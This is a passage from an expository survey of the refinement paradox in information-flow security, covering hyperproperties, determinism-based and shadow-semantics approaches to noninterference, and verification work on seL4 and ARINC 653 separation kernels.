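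*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) examines an operation for sending messages whose specification prevents the sender from learning the receiver's full status. The standard proof technique accepts a secure implementation, but it also accepts one that gives the sender information about the receiver. In another of the paper's examples, a complete run of the operation is harmless, but another thread can see a counter change partway through, which reveals information.

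### Which requirements survive refinement

A hyperproperty H is subset-closed when

for every T ∈ H and every T′ ⊆ T, T′ ∈ H.

The refinements of T are its subsets, so refinement always preserves a requirement if and only if the requirement is subset-closed. Clarkson and Schneider reach the same condition by asking when a system satisfies H if and only if all its refinements do. The "if" direction always holds because every system is a refinement of itself, and the "only if" direction holds for all systems exactly when H is subset-closed.

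Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, because a refinement can keep two traces t₁ and t₂ but remove the trace t₃ that combines them. In the diary example, if t₁ is (0, A) and t₂ is (1, B), then t₃ is (0, B), which the leaking assistant cannot produce.

Observational determinism is subset-closed because it only requires each pair of traces to meet a condition. Any two traces of a refinement were already traces of the original system, so they met the condition there. The same reasoning applies to every requirement stated using only "for all traces", without "there is a trace".

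Refinement also preserves all hypersafety properties. Suppose that H is hypersafety, T′ refines T, and T′ violates H. Then some finite set M of finite traces, with M ≤ T′, proves the violation. Each trace in M is the beginning of a trace in T′, which is also in T, so M ≤ T. M therefore proves that T violates H too. Hence, if T satisfies H, so does every refinement of T.

Not every requirement that survives refinement is hypersafety. Guaranteed service, for example, is a trace property, so refinement preserves it, but no finite evidence can prove a violation. Its lift is hyperliveness, so a hyperliveness requirement can survive refinement. The requirements that refinement can break are those that can depend on the presence of particular traces.

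Refinement can also violate policies that have nothing to do with secrets. For example, a system can meet a limit on mean response time over all its executions, while a refinement that keeps only the slowest executions exceeds the limit.

Subset closure matters for compilers too, as *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) explains. If every trace of the compiled program is also a trace of the source program, compilation is a refinement, so it preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties. These include the versions of noninterference that only compare pairs of runs. But the guarantee covers only what the traces record, which may not include running time.

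The rule that hypersafety survives refinement has one exception. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is hypersafety only for deterministic state machines, and Clarkson and Schneider warn that such requirements may not survive a refinement that leaves that class. For example, {(–, A), (0, A), (1, A)} passes the deletion test. Removing (–, A), the run in which the owner enters nothing, leaves {(0, A), (1, A)}, which fails the test because that run is missing. The smaller system still always recommends A, so it leaks nothing, but it is no longer one of Goguen and Meseguer's machines, which must be able to run without commands.

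A refinement can also leak information if it falls outside the class of systems for which the policy is hypersafety. An encryption scheme has perfect indistinguishability when the probability of each ciphertext does not depend on the message. Clarkson and Schneider show that this policy is hypersafety for the class of encryption schemes but is not subset-closed in general. For example, a scheme can encrypt a one-bit message by flipping it if a random key bit is 1 and leaving it unchanged if the key bit is 0. In a refinement that keeps only the traces in which the key bit is 0, the ciphertext is always the message itself.

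### Is it a paradox?

McIver and Morgan say that the refinement paradox is not a paradox. In their view, the example shows only that refinement depends on which properties one chooses to preserve. Ordinary refinement does not preserve speed either, since a slow program can refine a fast one, and people don't call that a paradox.

They trace the confusion to two specifications that the usual models treat as identical. Applied to the diary assistant, one is "always recommend A, or always recommend B", and the other is "always recommend either A or B". The first permits two deterministic assistants, both secure. The second also permits the two that reveal the bit. If we pool the traces of all the assistants that each specification permits, we get the same four traces in both cases, so a set of traces cannot express the difference. A hyperproperty can. The first specification is

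{{(0, A), (1, A)}, {(0, B), (1, B)}},

which keeps the traces of each permitted assistant together. McIver and Morgan think the usual models are right to ignore this distinction in everyday programming, where it makes no difference.

Jaeger and Hardin also suggest that "paradox" may be an overstatement, for two reasons. The first is that refinement concerns what results a program produces, whereas confidentiality concerns how it produces them. This is not quite right for noninterference, which one can define entirely by comparing the inputs and outputs of several runs. The second, more convincing reason is that refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, but there is no reason to expect it to preserve properties of the specification itself. The independence of recommendation and diary is a property of the whole set of four traces, and the specification does not include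 it as a requirement.

Roscoe objects to the other half of the supposed paradox, the claim that the original specification was secure. In a 1996 paper with Woodcock and Wulf, which McIver and Morgan quote, Roscoe wrote that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave as though it were insecure. On this view, the specification with four traces was insecure before any refinement, because it permits an assistant that reveals the diary, and the mistake was to adopt a definition of security that accepted it.

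McIver and Morgan's measure of leakage is consistent with Roscoe's view of such specifications. They assume each open choice is settled in the worst way, so "choose a public value" counts as able to reveal as much of the secret as the public variable can hold. In *The Shadow Knows*, however, Morgan treats the same kind of statement as revealing nothing.

The two verdicts depend on different interpretations of the open choice. If the implementer may make the choice in any way, including by using the secret, Roscoe is right that the specification is insecure. This interpretation is safer when the implementer might be malicious. If the choice is made without access to the secret, as with a coin toss, the specification is secure, but ordinary refinement is too permissive because it also allows programs that use the secret to make the choice. Roscoe (1995), in *CSP and determinism in security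 modelling*, adopts the first interpretation and argues that the low observer's view of a secure system should be deterministic.

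## First view: leave no visible choice open

The simplest remedy for the refinement paradox is to leave no choice open if the low user can see its outcome. *Non-interference through Determinism* (Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, 1994) defines a system as secure if it looks deterministic to the low user once the high users' actions are hidden.

Developers at the time usually wrote a security model separately from the functional specification, and then had to show that the two corresponded. In the journal version of their paper, Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf (1996) express security within an ordinary specification language and show that refinement preserves it.

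### Why security under every refinement requires determinism

Suppose we want every implementation of a specification to be secure. Consider a system that takes a secret value h and a public input l, then gives one visible output. Let S(h, l) be the set of outputs the specification allows, which is never empty because the system accepts all inputs. A deterministic implementation picks one output from each S(h, l), and it is secure if that output depends only on l.

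If there are at least two secret values and every implementation is secure, then for each public input l the specification allows only one output, the same for every secret h. To prove this, suppose it allows two different outputs, a and b, for the same public input.

If a specification allows output a for one secret and output b for another, an implementation can output a for the first and b for the second, which leaks information about the secret.

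If the specification allows two different outputs, a and b, for the same secret h₁, take another secret h₂ and any output c that the specification allows for h₂. Since c cannot equal both a and b, an implementation can output c for h₂ and, for h₁, whichever of a and b differs from c. This implementation leaks too, because its output differs between the two secrets.

Conversely, if the specification allows only one output for each public input, all implementations behave identically and none of them leaks.

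For one-step systems, this condition is the same as observational determinism. Someone who prefers the more lenient generalized noninterference therefore still needs observational determinism if every refinement must be secure. In the diary example, the specification has to name the restaurant.

The proof assumes that an implementation can assign outputs to secrets in any way the specification allows. The main objections to this view concern systems in which the part that makes the choice cannot read the secret.

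### Spies and insiders

*Semantic models for information flow* (Lowe, 2004) describes two threats that Roscoe distinguishes. One is a spy, a low user who tries to find out what a high user is doing without the high user's knowledge. The other is an insider, or "mole", a high user who deliberately passes information to a low user, perhaps in a code they agreed on beforehand.

An open choice can hide information from a spy and still help an insider. Lowe adapts an example by Wittbold and Johnson, in which the system holds two bits, k₁ and k₂, and the specification leaves their values open. In each round, the high user either asks for k₁ or enters a bit x, and the low user receives one bit:

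- If the high user asks for k₁, the system shows it to the high user, sends k₂ to the low user and chooses a new k₂.
- If the high user enters x, the system sends the low user x ⊕ k₁, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It then chooses new values for both k₁ and k₂.

The low user might receive any sequence of bits whatever the high user enters, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. But an insider who wants to send the bit b can ask for k₁ in one round and enter b ⊕ k₁ in the next. The low user then receives b ⊕ k₁ ⊕ k₁, which is b. The insider can repeat this to send one bit every two rounds. Generalized noninterference allows this leak because it covers only the relation between the high user's inputs and what the low user sees, and leaves out what the high user learns from the system along the way.

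The insider's trick depends on the open choice. If k₁ were always 0, the low user would receive x, and generalized noninterference would reject the system. If the low user's view is deterministic, nothing the high user does can change it, so the insider has no way to signal. McIver and Morgan say that the insider threat prompted researchers to base definitions of security on determinism.

In *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, Roscoe and Huang (2013) consider insiders harder to guard against in practice. They add that if we don't know what the high user might do, proving that no information flows is the same task for both threats.

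### Testing the low user's view

Roscoe's definition uses CSP (communicating sequential processes), a notation that describes a process by the events it can take part in. The process accepts or refuses events that its environment offers. It is nondeterministic if, after some sequence of events, it might either accept or refuse the same next event.

We obtain the low user's view by hiding the high events and allowing for the high user doing anything at any time, including nothing. Suppose the diary assistant gives a recommendation only after its owner has made an entry. A friend who asks for a recommendation may or may not get one, so the friend's view is nondeterministic and the assistant fails the test. An assistant that gives the same recommendation with or without an entry passes.

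Any refinement of a process that meets this definition also meets it. If one process refines another, its low view also refines the other's low view. In CSP, the deterministic processes are exactly those with no refinements other than themselves. So if a specification's low view is deterministic, every refinement of the specification has the same low view.

The model checker FDR can efficiently test whether a system meets Roscoe's definition, and Lowe considers this one of the definition's most appealing features. The developer combines the system with a component that may accept or refuse any high event at any moment, then hides the high events. FDR then checks whether the result is deterministic.

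For a system with finitely many states, one way to do this check is to search for two states reachable by the same low events, where one accepts some low event and the other refuses it. A system with n states has at most n² pairs to examine. When the search finds such a pair, the events that led to it show the developer how the low user's view can vary.

### Concurrent programs

In a program with several threads, the scheduler decides which thread runs next. *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) discusses a program with three threads. One sets a public variable to true, another sets it to false, and the third copies a secret into it. The variable can end up true or false whatever the secret is, so a possibilistic definition accepts the program. But if the scheduler tends to run the third thread last, the variable usually ends up equal to the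 secret. Even if all orders are equally likely, it equals the secret two times out of three.

Zdancewic and Myers therefore require observational determinism but allow a nondeterministic scheduler. They forbid races, in which two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. A program whose threads write to two different locations is acceptable, even though either write may come first, because the order doesn't affect the sequence of values at any one location.

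This freedom depends on assuming a weaker observer. Zdancewic and Myers compare the values at each location separately, so their definition accepts a program in which a secret determines which of two public locations changes first. They argue that another thread could detect the order only through a race, which they forbid, but someone watching both locations from outside could still detect it. They also leave out the program's total running time, arguing that outside observers are harder to control and that other techniques, such as padding the running time, can deal with them.

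Giffhorn and Snelting (2014), in *A new algorithm for low-deterministic security*, check concurrent programs against a version of the same requirement by analysing how the parts of a program depend on each other. They say their algorithm avoids restrictions and gaps in earlier approaches.

### The seL4 proof

The approach has also worked for a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. seL4 is a small general-purpose kernel that can divide programs into partitions and restrict which partitions may send information to which others. A team had already spent about 25 person-years proving that seL4's C code refines an abstract specification. Proving noninterference for the specification and using the refinement proof to extend the result to the code would save a great deal of work.

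That plan requires a version of noninterference that refinement preserves. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published one in 2012, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, and proved that it rules out visible choice. Their condition applies to two states that look the same to an observing partition and that also match in the scheduler and in any partition that may influence the observing one. The same action, taken from both states, must lead to states that still look the same to the observing partition. Every state matches itself, so if one action can lead from a single state to two different outcomes, the observing partition must be unable to tell them apart.

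By then the team had proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the specification, in less than 15 person-months. The remaining functions were too abstract, because their open choices represented confidential information that was not in the specification.

*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports a complete proof for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. In several places, the kernel uses data in its own memory to make a choice that users can see. The specification left out this data, so the choice appeared open. The team made the specification more concrete until these choices were no longer open, then proved again that the code refines it. Some open choices remained, such as how the kernel assigns certain internal identifiers, but the proof guarantees that users never see their outcome.

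The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work. Nearly half of that work, about 23 person-months, went into removing visible choice by making the specification more deterministic. The information-flow proof took about 26 person-months and a new scheduler took 2. Murray and colleagues still consider this effort worthwhile, because they estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

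Apart from the scheduler, which gives each partition fixed turns, the code needed only one minor change. The team dealt with other leaks by restricting how people may configure the kernel. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a partition that gives up its permission can learn whether another partition still has one. To prevent this, the proof assumes that the initial setup stores a spare copy of every permission that crosses a partition boundary, in a place where no partition can delete it.

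The theorem doesn't cover timing. A partition can make a system call just before its turn ends and so delay the next partition, and partitions may also affect each other's speed through shared caches. The proof also assumes that:

- devices cannot access memory directly, and all interrupts except the timer's are off;
- the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct.

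The hardware assumption is easy to violate by accident. Someone could adapt seL4 to a processor with extra registers but forget to clear them between partitions. If the kernel never reads those registers, the proof might still succeed, even though one partition could leave data there for the next. Murray and Sewell (2013) removed the need to trust the compiler by extending the security theorems to the kernel's binary code.

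### Choices that reveal nothing

Requiring determinism also rules out choices that seem harmless. Lowe's simplest example is a process that performs one of two low events and has no high events. An assistant that may recommend either restaurant and has no access to a diary is such a process. It fails Roscoe's test even though there is no high user who could send anything.

Zdancewic and Myers partly defend this strictness. A program might have two threads, one that sets a public variable to true and one that sets it to false. The program contains no secrets, but it may share a processor cache with another program that does. If a secret affects what the other program loads into the cache, it can also affect which of the two threads finishes last. Zdancewic and Myers note that researchers have demonstrated such attacks. A choice that looks harmless may therefore depend on a secret elsewhere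 in the machine, but this is no reason to reject the choice if the program runs in isolation.

This view has more trouble with encryption. If one bit is encrypted with a random key bit, either ciphertext is possible for every message, so the low view is nondeterministic. Yet the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message when both key values are equally likely. Treating the key as a secret input doesn't help, because the visible ciphertext would then depend on a secret. A definition has to take probabilities into account to accept this scheme.

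### Choices that the high user cannot influence

Lowe argues that a choice is dangerous only if the high user can influence its outcome. Consider two specifications of an assistant whose owner may or may not make a diary entry:

- In the first, the owner makes an entry or doesn't, and the assistant then either offers a recommendation or refuses.
- In the second, the assistant decides at the start whether to offer a recommendation, and the owner then makes an entry or doesn't.

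The standard models of CSP treat these two specifications as equivalent, and Roscoe's definition rejects both. Lowe rejects only the first, because a programmer could implement it so that the assistant offers a recommendation exactly when the owner has made an entry. The second doesn't allow this, because the assistant decides before the owner acts. But deciding first protects only what the owner does later. If the diary already contained a secret when the assistant decided, the order of events would not stop a programmer from making the decision depend on it.

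To express the difference, Lowe labels the open choices in a process and imagines a "demon" that settles them by a fixed ranking of the labels. A choice keeps its label whether or not the high user has acted, so the demon must settle it the same way in both cases. In the first specification, the choice after an entry and the choice without one have different labels, so the demon may settle them differently. A system is secure if, whatever the demon's ranking, no high action changes what the low user can do. Lowe proves that every system that passes Roscoe's test also passes this one.

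The more permissive definition loses some of the advantages of determinism. Two systems that are secure by Lowe's definition can become insecure when they run side by side. More seriously, the refinement paradox returns. Lowe gives an example of a secure process in which a timeout determines which of two events the low user can perform. Even under Lowe's stricter notion of refinement, this process has a refinement in which the high user's action can determine which event is available instead. Lowe suggests that a still stricter notion, which also compares the internal states of the two processes, might avoid the problem.

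Lowe's objection also applies to systems built from separate components. Suppose one component stores the diary and another, unconnected component picks the restaurant. Together they can produce all four traces of the diary example, and one refinement of this set is the assistant that reveals the bit. But refining each component separately cannot produce that assistant, because the component that picks the restaurant never receives the bit. Oxford University Computing Laboratory's *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* (2008) makes the general point that a requirement covering every refinement can wrongly reject a system if some of the refinements are not possible implementations. The derivation of determinism fails in such cases because it assumes that every refinement is a possible implementation.

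### Choices that no refinement can remove

Roscoe and Huang wanted to detect leaks through timing, which ordinary CSP cannot represent, so they used Timed CSP, a version that records when events happen. They found that the original definition does not work there because many processes in Timed CSP have no deterministic refinement.

In Timed CSP, for example, a process that offers an event for one second and then withdraws it has a choice that no refinement can remove. An event remains on offer until something happens, so at exactly one second the event is still available but the withdrawal is also due. Either may come first, so the process can accept or refuse the event at that moment. Withdrawing the offer earlier would make the process refuse the event when the specification requires it to accept, and withdrawing it later would let the event happen when the specification forbids it.

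Roscoe and Huang therefore replace "deterministic" with "maximally refined". They require that the low user's view cannot be refined further, though it may still contain some choice. In ordinary CSP the two conditions are the same, because the maximally refined processes are exactly the deterministic ones. The new condition keeps the main benefit of the original, since refining the system cannot change a low view that is already maximally refined. FDR can check the new condition, but its built-in test for determinism is no longer enough.

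## Second view: allow only refinements that keep secrets

Requiring determinism rules out encryption with random keys, one of the main ways of keeping a secret. The second view allows open choices in the specification and changes the definition of refinement, so that "output the secret" no longer counts as a refinement of "output anything".

This approach also suits systems that reveal something on purpose. A payroll program may publish an average salary, and an auction must announce a winner, so neither can satisfy noninterference outright. Morgan therefore asks whether a program is at least as secure as its specification, which states what the program may reveal. If every refinement step passes this test, the developer doesn't need a separate security proof for the final program.

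### Repairing a proposed refinement

Mantel gives designers operators that adjust a proposed refinement until it is secure. The operators work for several definitions of security. Under the main one, the perfect security property, a low observer cannot deduce that a secret event has happened or that a possible secret event has not.

One proves this by grouping the system's states so that the low observer cannot tell apart two states in the same group. Two conditions must hold:

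- A secret event always leads to a state in the same group.
- If a public event is possible in one state, it is possible in every state of that group, and the resulting states also share a group.

Such a grouping is called an unwinding relation. Forbidding a secret event in any state preserves both conditions, but forbidding a public event in only some states of a group breaks the second. Two operators repair this. One forbids the event throughout the group, so it removes at least what the designer asked for. The other forbids the event only if the designer asked to forbid it throughout the group, so it removes at most what the designer asked for.

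Mantel's example has two public events, a and b, and a secret event s. The designer wants b to wait until a or s has happened. This leaks because an observer who sees b before a learns that s has happened. The remove-at-least operator also forbids b when only s has happened, so b must always wait for a. The remove-at-most operator lets b happen at any time. The only restriction left is that, if b happens first, s must wait for a. This result is secure but useless to the designer, who wanted to restrict b.

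Mantel proves that both operators are optimal for a single step, assuming the finest grouping that meets the two conditions and some limits on what the designer may ask to remove. The remove-at-least operator then forbids nothing unnecessarily, and the remove-at-most operator removes as much of what was requested as the two conditions allow. After one step, however, the grouping is often no longer the finest, and Mantel leaves open how to find the finest one in practice. The operators are also optimal only relative to the two conditions. These guarantee security, but a system might be secure without meeting them for the chosen grouping.

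Mantel's method also handles systems with several observers, where closing a leak to Ana can open one to Ben. A more general operator merges the groupings of all observers who can see an event, then forbids the event throughout the merged group. The drawback is that one small design decision can remove a lot of behaviour.

### Choices that must stay unpredictable

Some choices that a specification leaves open are for the implementer to decide, but others must stay unpredictable. Ordinary refinement lets a programmer settle on restaurant A permanently, which is fine, but it also lets them settle on one encryption key in advance, which defeats the purpose of encryption.

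Jürjens's 2001 remedy represents the two kinds of choice differently. Open choices represent only what is left to the implementer, while special symbols represent keys and other values that must stay unpredictable. Refinement can settle the open choices but cannot replace a key with a known constant. Ordinary refinement therefore preserves secrecy, which doesn't depend on leaving any choice open.

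This works for a narrow notion of secrecy. In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic object that Jürjens counts a secret as leaked only if the program outputs it, and so ignores anything an adversary can infer, as when a restaurant recommendation reveals the diary bit.

### Leaks that the specification already has

Alur and colleagues also find Mantel's approach too rigid, because it assumes the specification satisfies a fixed, strong security property. They want to require an implementation to keep only the secrets its specification keeps.

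In this view, secrecy depends on what an observer can conclude about a run. The observer knows which runs are possible and sees part of the current one. Suppose the property is that the diary bit is 1. If it holds in every possible run that looks the same to the observer as the current one, the observer can conclude that the bit is 1. If it holds in none of them, the observer can conclude that the bit is not 1. Otherwise, the observer can't tell. The property is secret if the observer can't tell in any run of interest.

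An implementation is then a secrecy-preserving refinement if each of its runs has a counterpart in the specification that looks the same to the observer and supports every conclusion the observer can draw from the implementation's run. If the specification allows all four diary traces, a friend who sees a recommendation of A is left with "maybe". In the program that reveals the bit, the friend learns from the same recommendation that the owner is well, so the program is not an acceptable refinement. The assistant that always recommends A is acceptable.

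To prove such a refinement, Alur and colleagues combine two conditions. Every trace of the implementation must be a trace of the specification, as in ordinary refinement. The implementation must also simulate the specification, which means it can match each step of the specification with a step that looks the same and leads to a state with the same secret properties. Simulation guarantees that every secret value the observer had to consider possible under the specification is still possible under the implementation.

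Alur and colleagues prove that the μ-calculus, a very expressive logic for branching behaviour, cannot express secrecy in general, so standard model checkers cannot test for it directly. Existing verification tools can, however, check simulation.

The proof method is much stricter than the definition, though. An implementation that matches every step of its specification must keep all of the specification's visible behaviour. The assistant that always recommends A fails this test because it never recommends B, which the specification allows. The method can therefore justify changes to a program's internal workings, but not settling a visible choice, which is one of the main reasons to refine a specification.

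### The shadow of a secret

Morgan instead keeps track of the observer's uncertainty while the program runs. The program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. Morgan adds a third variable H, the shadow, which is the set of values that h might have as far as the observer can tell. The observer knows the program's text and sees v, but not h. Each kind of statement changes the shadow in its own way:

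| Statement | New shadow |
|---|---|
| Set v to an expression | The values in the old shadow for which the expression gives the value now seen in v |
| Choose v from a set | The values in the old shadow for which the set contains the value now seen in v |
| Set h to an expression | Every result the expression can have for values in the old shadow |
| Choose h from a set | Every member the set can have for values in the old shadow |
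| Branch on a condition | The values in the old shadow that are consistent with the branch taken |

For example, suppose a program chooses h from {0, 1, 2, 3} and then sets v to the remainder when h is divided by 2. If the observer sees that v is 0, the shadow shrinks from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 2}.

A specification S is refined by an implementation I when, from every starting point,

for every final triple (v, h, H₁) that I can produce, S can produce a triple (v, h, H₂) with H₂ ⊆ H₁.

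The implementation must leave the observer at least as uncertain as the specification does. If an observer of the implementation can conclude that h lies in some set X, then H₁ ⊆ X. Since H₂ ⊆ H₁, we also have H₂ ⊆ X, so an observer of the specification could have reached the same conclusion.

We can test the standard example of the paradox, which replaces "choose v from T" with "set v to h". Let T be {0, 1}, let h be 0, and suppose the observer initially knows nothing about h, so the shadow is {0, 1}.

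1. "Choose v from T" can end in (0, 0, {0, 1}) or (1, 0, {0, 1}). The choice doesn't involve h, so seeing v rules out nothing.
2. "Set v to h" can end only in (0, 0, {0}). If h had been 1, the observer would have seen 1.
3. For this to be a refinement, the specification would need a final triple (0, 0, H₂) with H₂ ⊆ {0}. Its only triple with v = 0 and h = 0 has the shadow {0, 1}, which is not a subset of {0}.

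The condition therefore rules out "set v to h" but allows "set v to 0", which ends in (0, 0, {0, 1}), one of the specification's triples.

More generally, suppose T contains every value that v can take. Morgan shows that a program refines "choose v from T" exactly when its possible final values of v are the same for every value of h. In the diary example, the programmer can still settle the choice, provided it doesn't depend on the diary's contents. Morgan's condition accepts three of the nine usable refinements, the same three that satisfy generalized noninterference.

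### Why the condition compares triples

*How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) begins with a simpler condition that compares the visible results and the shadows separately. It shows with three examples that this condition fails when the program is part of a larger one.

The first example compares "set h to 0" with "choose h from {0, 1}". Neither changes v, and the second leaves the observer more uncertain, so the simpler condition accepts it as a refinement of the first. But if the next statement copies h into v, the second program can output 1 and the first cannot. The condition must therefore compare the values of h too, even though the observer never sees them directly.

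In the second example, both programs choose h from {0, 1}. One then sets v to h, and the other sets v to 1 − h. They have the same possible values of v, the same possible values of h and the same possible shadows. But if the next statement adds h to v, v becomes 0 or 2 in the first program and always 1 in the second. The condition must therefore compare v and h as a pair.

The third example shows why the shadow has to be part of the same comparison. Two programs can each produce any combination of v and h from {0, 1}. The first reveals h only when v is 0, and the second only when v is 1. If the next statement secretly chooses a new h whenever v is 0, it repairs the leak in the first program but not in the second.

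Morgan also shows that the final condition is no stricter than necessary. Whenever this condition rejects a refinement, one can add code after both programs so that even the simpler condition would reject it.

### Perfect recall and visible branches

The rules for the shadow assume a powerful observer, who remembers every earlier value of v and sees which branch the program takes. Morgan compares this observer to someone running the program in a debugger, who can pause it between any two statements and inspect the visible variables. He argues that stepwise refinement rules out assuming a weaker observer, who sees v only at the start and end, though such an observer might seem more realistic.

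The argument relies on a few principles that make refinement practical. Refining part of a program must refine the whole program. Ordinary refinements that involve only visible variables must remain valid, and so must the rules for regrouping statements and for exchanging expressions known to be equal. Without these principles, a developer would have to inspect the entire program before making any local change.

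Does a program that sets v to h and then to 0 reveal h? Suppose the next statement is "choose v from T".

1. "Set v to 0, then choose v from T" has the same effect as "choose v from T", so we can drop the middle statement. This leaves "set v to h, then choose v from T".
2. "Choose v from T" can be refined to "do nothing", because v already has a value in T. This step involves only the visible variable.
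3. What remains is "set v to h", which reveals h.

Refinement must never add a leak, so the original program must already have revealed h, even though it set v to 0 afterwards. The observer must therefore have perfect recall, meaning that it remembers earlier values of v.

A similar argument applies to branches. Suppose a program either sets h to 0 or sets h to 1, and then chooses v from {0, 1}. We can move the choice of v into each branch and refine it to "set v to 0" in the first branch and "set v to 1" in the second. In both branches v now equals h, so we can write "set v to h" instead. The resulting program reveals h, so the original must have revealed it too. It could only have done so by letting the observer see which branch it took.

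The shadow semantics therefore distinguishes two programs that most programmers would consider identical. "Choose h from {0, 1}" is a single step that leaves the shadow {0, 1}. "Either set h to 0 or set h to 1" leaves the shadow {0} or {1}, because the observer sees which branch is taken.

Some developers will find this observer too pessimistic. Morgan lets them mark part of a program as atomic, so that the observer sees only its start and end, but they can then no longer refine anything inside it. For example, "either set h to 0 or set h to 1" hides h if marked as atomic. Refining it internally to "set h to 0" would reveal h, so the rules forbid that step.

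### Deriving a protocol

The shadow semantics can handle the encryption example that determinism cannot. Suppose a program picks a hidden key and publishes the encrypted message. Morgan proves that if the set of possible ciphertexts is the same for every message, this program refines "do nothing" and so reveals nothing about the message. But the semantics doesn't model probabilities, so the result would hold even if the key were almost always 0.

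Morgan uses this result to derive Rivest's protocol for oblivious transfer. Alice has two messages, m₀ and m₁, and Bob wants the one numbered c. Bob must learn nothing about the other message, and Alice must not learn c. As before, ⊕ gives 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones.

1. A trusted helper gives Alice two random strings, r₀ and r₁. The helper gives Bob a random bit d and the matching string r_d, then leaves.
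2. Bob sends Alice the bit e = c ⊕ d. Alice doesn't know d, so e tells her nothing about c.
3. Alice encrypts m₀ with the string numbered e and m₁ with the other string, and sends Bob both results.
4. Message c is now encrypted with r_d, so Bob can decrypt it. The other message is encrypted with the string he never received.

From Bob's side, the specification is a single statement, "set m to the message Bob chose". It deliberately reveals one of Alice's messages, so trying to prove noninterference would be pointless. Morgan refines the statement step by step into the protocol, which shows that Bob learns no more than the specification allows. Ordinary refinement accepts a simpler program that sends Bob both messages and lets him keep the one he wants, but Morgan's refinement rejects it.

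### Refinement proofs for separation kernels

A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only through approved channels. ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft software, describes 57 services of such a kernel in more than 100 pages of informal text. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) models a major part of the standard at two levels of detail. The upper level covers partitions and the communication between them, and the lower level adds the processes inside each partition.

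Zhao and colleagues proved security for the upper level and carried it down by refinement, so only the variables and events new at the lower level needed new security proofs. While doing this and comparing the specification with the source code of three kernels, they found six ways information could leak. Their model covers single-core computers and treats every kernel call as indivisible, so no program can observe a call partway through.

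With several cores, another thread may be watching. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* illustrates the problem with three threads. Thread 1 may send information to thread 2, thread 2 to thread 3, and thread 3 to thread 1, but no other direct flows are allowed. An insecure "send" operation breaks this policy in two ways:

- It adds 1 to a counter of attempted messages before checking whether the sender has permission, and subtracts 1 again if permission is refused. Thread 2 can signal to thread 1 by attempting a forbidden message, because thread 1 can see the counter change for a moment.
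- It tells the sender if the receiver's queue is full. Thread 2 can signal to thread 1 by emptying its queue or leaving it full.

An ordinary refinement proof can miss both leaks if it compares only the messages in the queues. An earlier technique, transparent trace refinement, detects the leak through the counter. Researchers developed it to verify a version of KVM, the Linux software for running virtual machines. It requires that whenever an implementation step changes what some thread can see, a specification step does so too. The specification has no step that changes the counter, so the proof fails.

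Transparent trace refinement works if the policy forbids all flows between threads, because the specification then has no visible changes that a forbidden change could be matched with. It is not enough if the policy allows some flows, because it doesn't check which thread caused a change. Suppose the policy forbids thread 1 from putting a message in thread 3's queue, but a faulty permission check lets it do so. The specification lets thread 2 put the same message in that queue. If the proof ignores which thread is running, the forbidden step can be matched with the permitted one, and the faulty program passes.

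The 2025 paper closes this gap by requiring the developer to map each step of the implementation to a particular step of the specification or to no step at all. A step mapped to nothing must leave every thread's view unchanged. Any other step must be performed by the same thread as the step it maps to. The relation between implementation states and specification states must also preserve what each thread can and cannot distinguish.

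In the secure version of "send", a thread locks the queue, adds the message and unlocks the queue. Other threads cannot see the queue while it is locked, so only the unlocking step maps to the specification's "send". In the insecure version, the change to the counter is visible but maps to no step in the specification, so the proof fails. The proof also fails for the misdirected message, because thread 1's step must now correspond to a step by thread 1, and the policy forbids that step.

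The paper applies the method to communication between partitions in the multicore version of ARINC 653 and to a sealed-bid auction. In the aircraft standard, it finds two leaks that researchers had already reported in the single-core version: the "queue full" reply, and a partition's ability to use another partition's communication ports by guessing their identifiers. Fixing the first leak removes some functionality, since the kernel must silently discard messages when the queue is full.

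The checks specific to security added little proof work, taking 48 of the 953 lines of proof input for the aircraft system (about 5%) and 46 of 719 for the auction (about 6%). These figures exclude the work of writing a suitable specification, which was considerable for seL4. Like the seL4 proof, the method rules out choices whose outcomes an observer can see, even in a program that reads no secrets. The paper describes this restriction as acceptable because seL4 and several other verified systems managed with it. The method therefore strengthens the refinement relation but also adopts the main restriction of the determinism approach.

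### Observations that the specification never mentions

A refinement can also leak by showing the observer something new. Kammüller's *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* gives the example of a website that tracks aircraft. Some locations are secretly marked as critical, and aircraft fly around them. If the website shows these detours, anyone can work out which locations are critical. A secure version shows each aircraft on its normal route and hides its real position.

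Now a developer adds a display of each aircraft's speed, calculated from its real position. The public positions haven't changed, so the new version is still a refinement in the ordinary sense. But an aircraft on a detour covers a different distance from the one shown on the map, so its displayed speed doesn't match its public positions, and this reveals the detour.

Kammüller adapts Morgan's shadow to detect this. In this version, each secret component of the system has its own shadow, and the system is secure if no step shrinks any of them. A refinement comes with a function that translates detailed states into abstract ones. Kammüller proves that a refinement preserves security if this function translates the detailed shadows into the abstract shadows and never merges two different shadows. The speed display fails this test because it shrinks the detailed shadows.

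The test also rejects some secure refinements. Suppose the developer adds a secret mark for critical flights and sends an aircraft on a detour only if both the flight and the location are critical. Nothing leaks, but the theorem does not apply because the abstract system has no separate component that could correspond to the new secret. Kammüller proved noninterference for the secure tracker in the proof assistant Isabelle. The general equivalence between the shadow condition and noninterference has been proved only on paper, because it covers components of different types in a way that Isabelle's logic cannot express.

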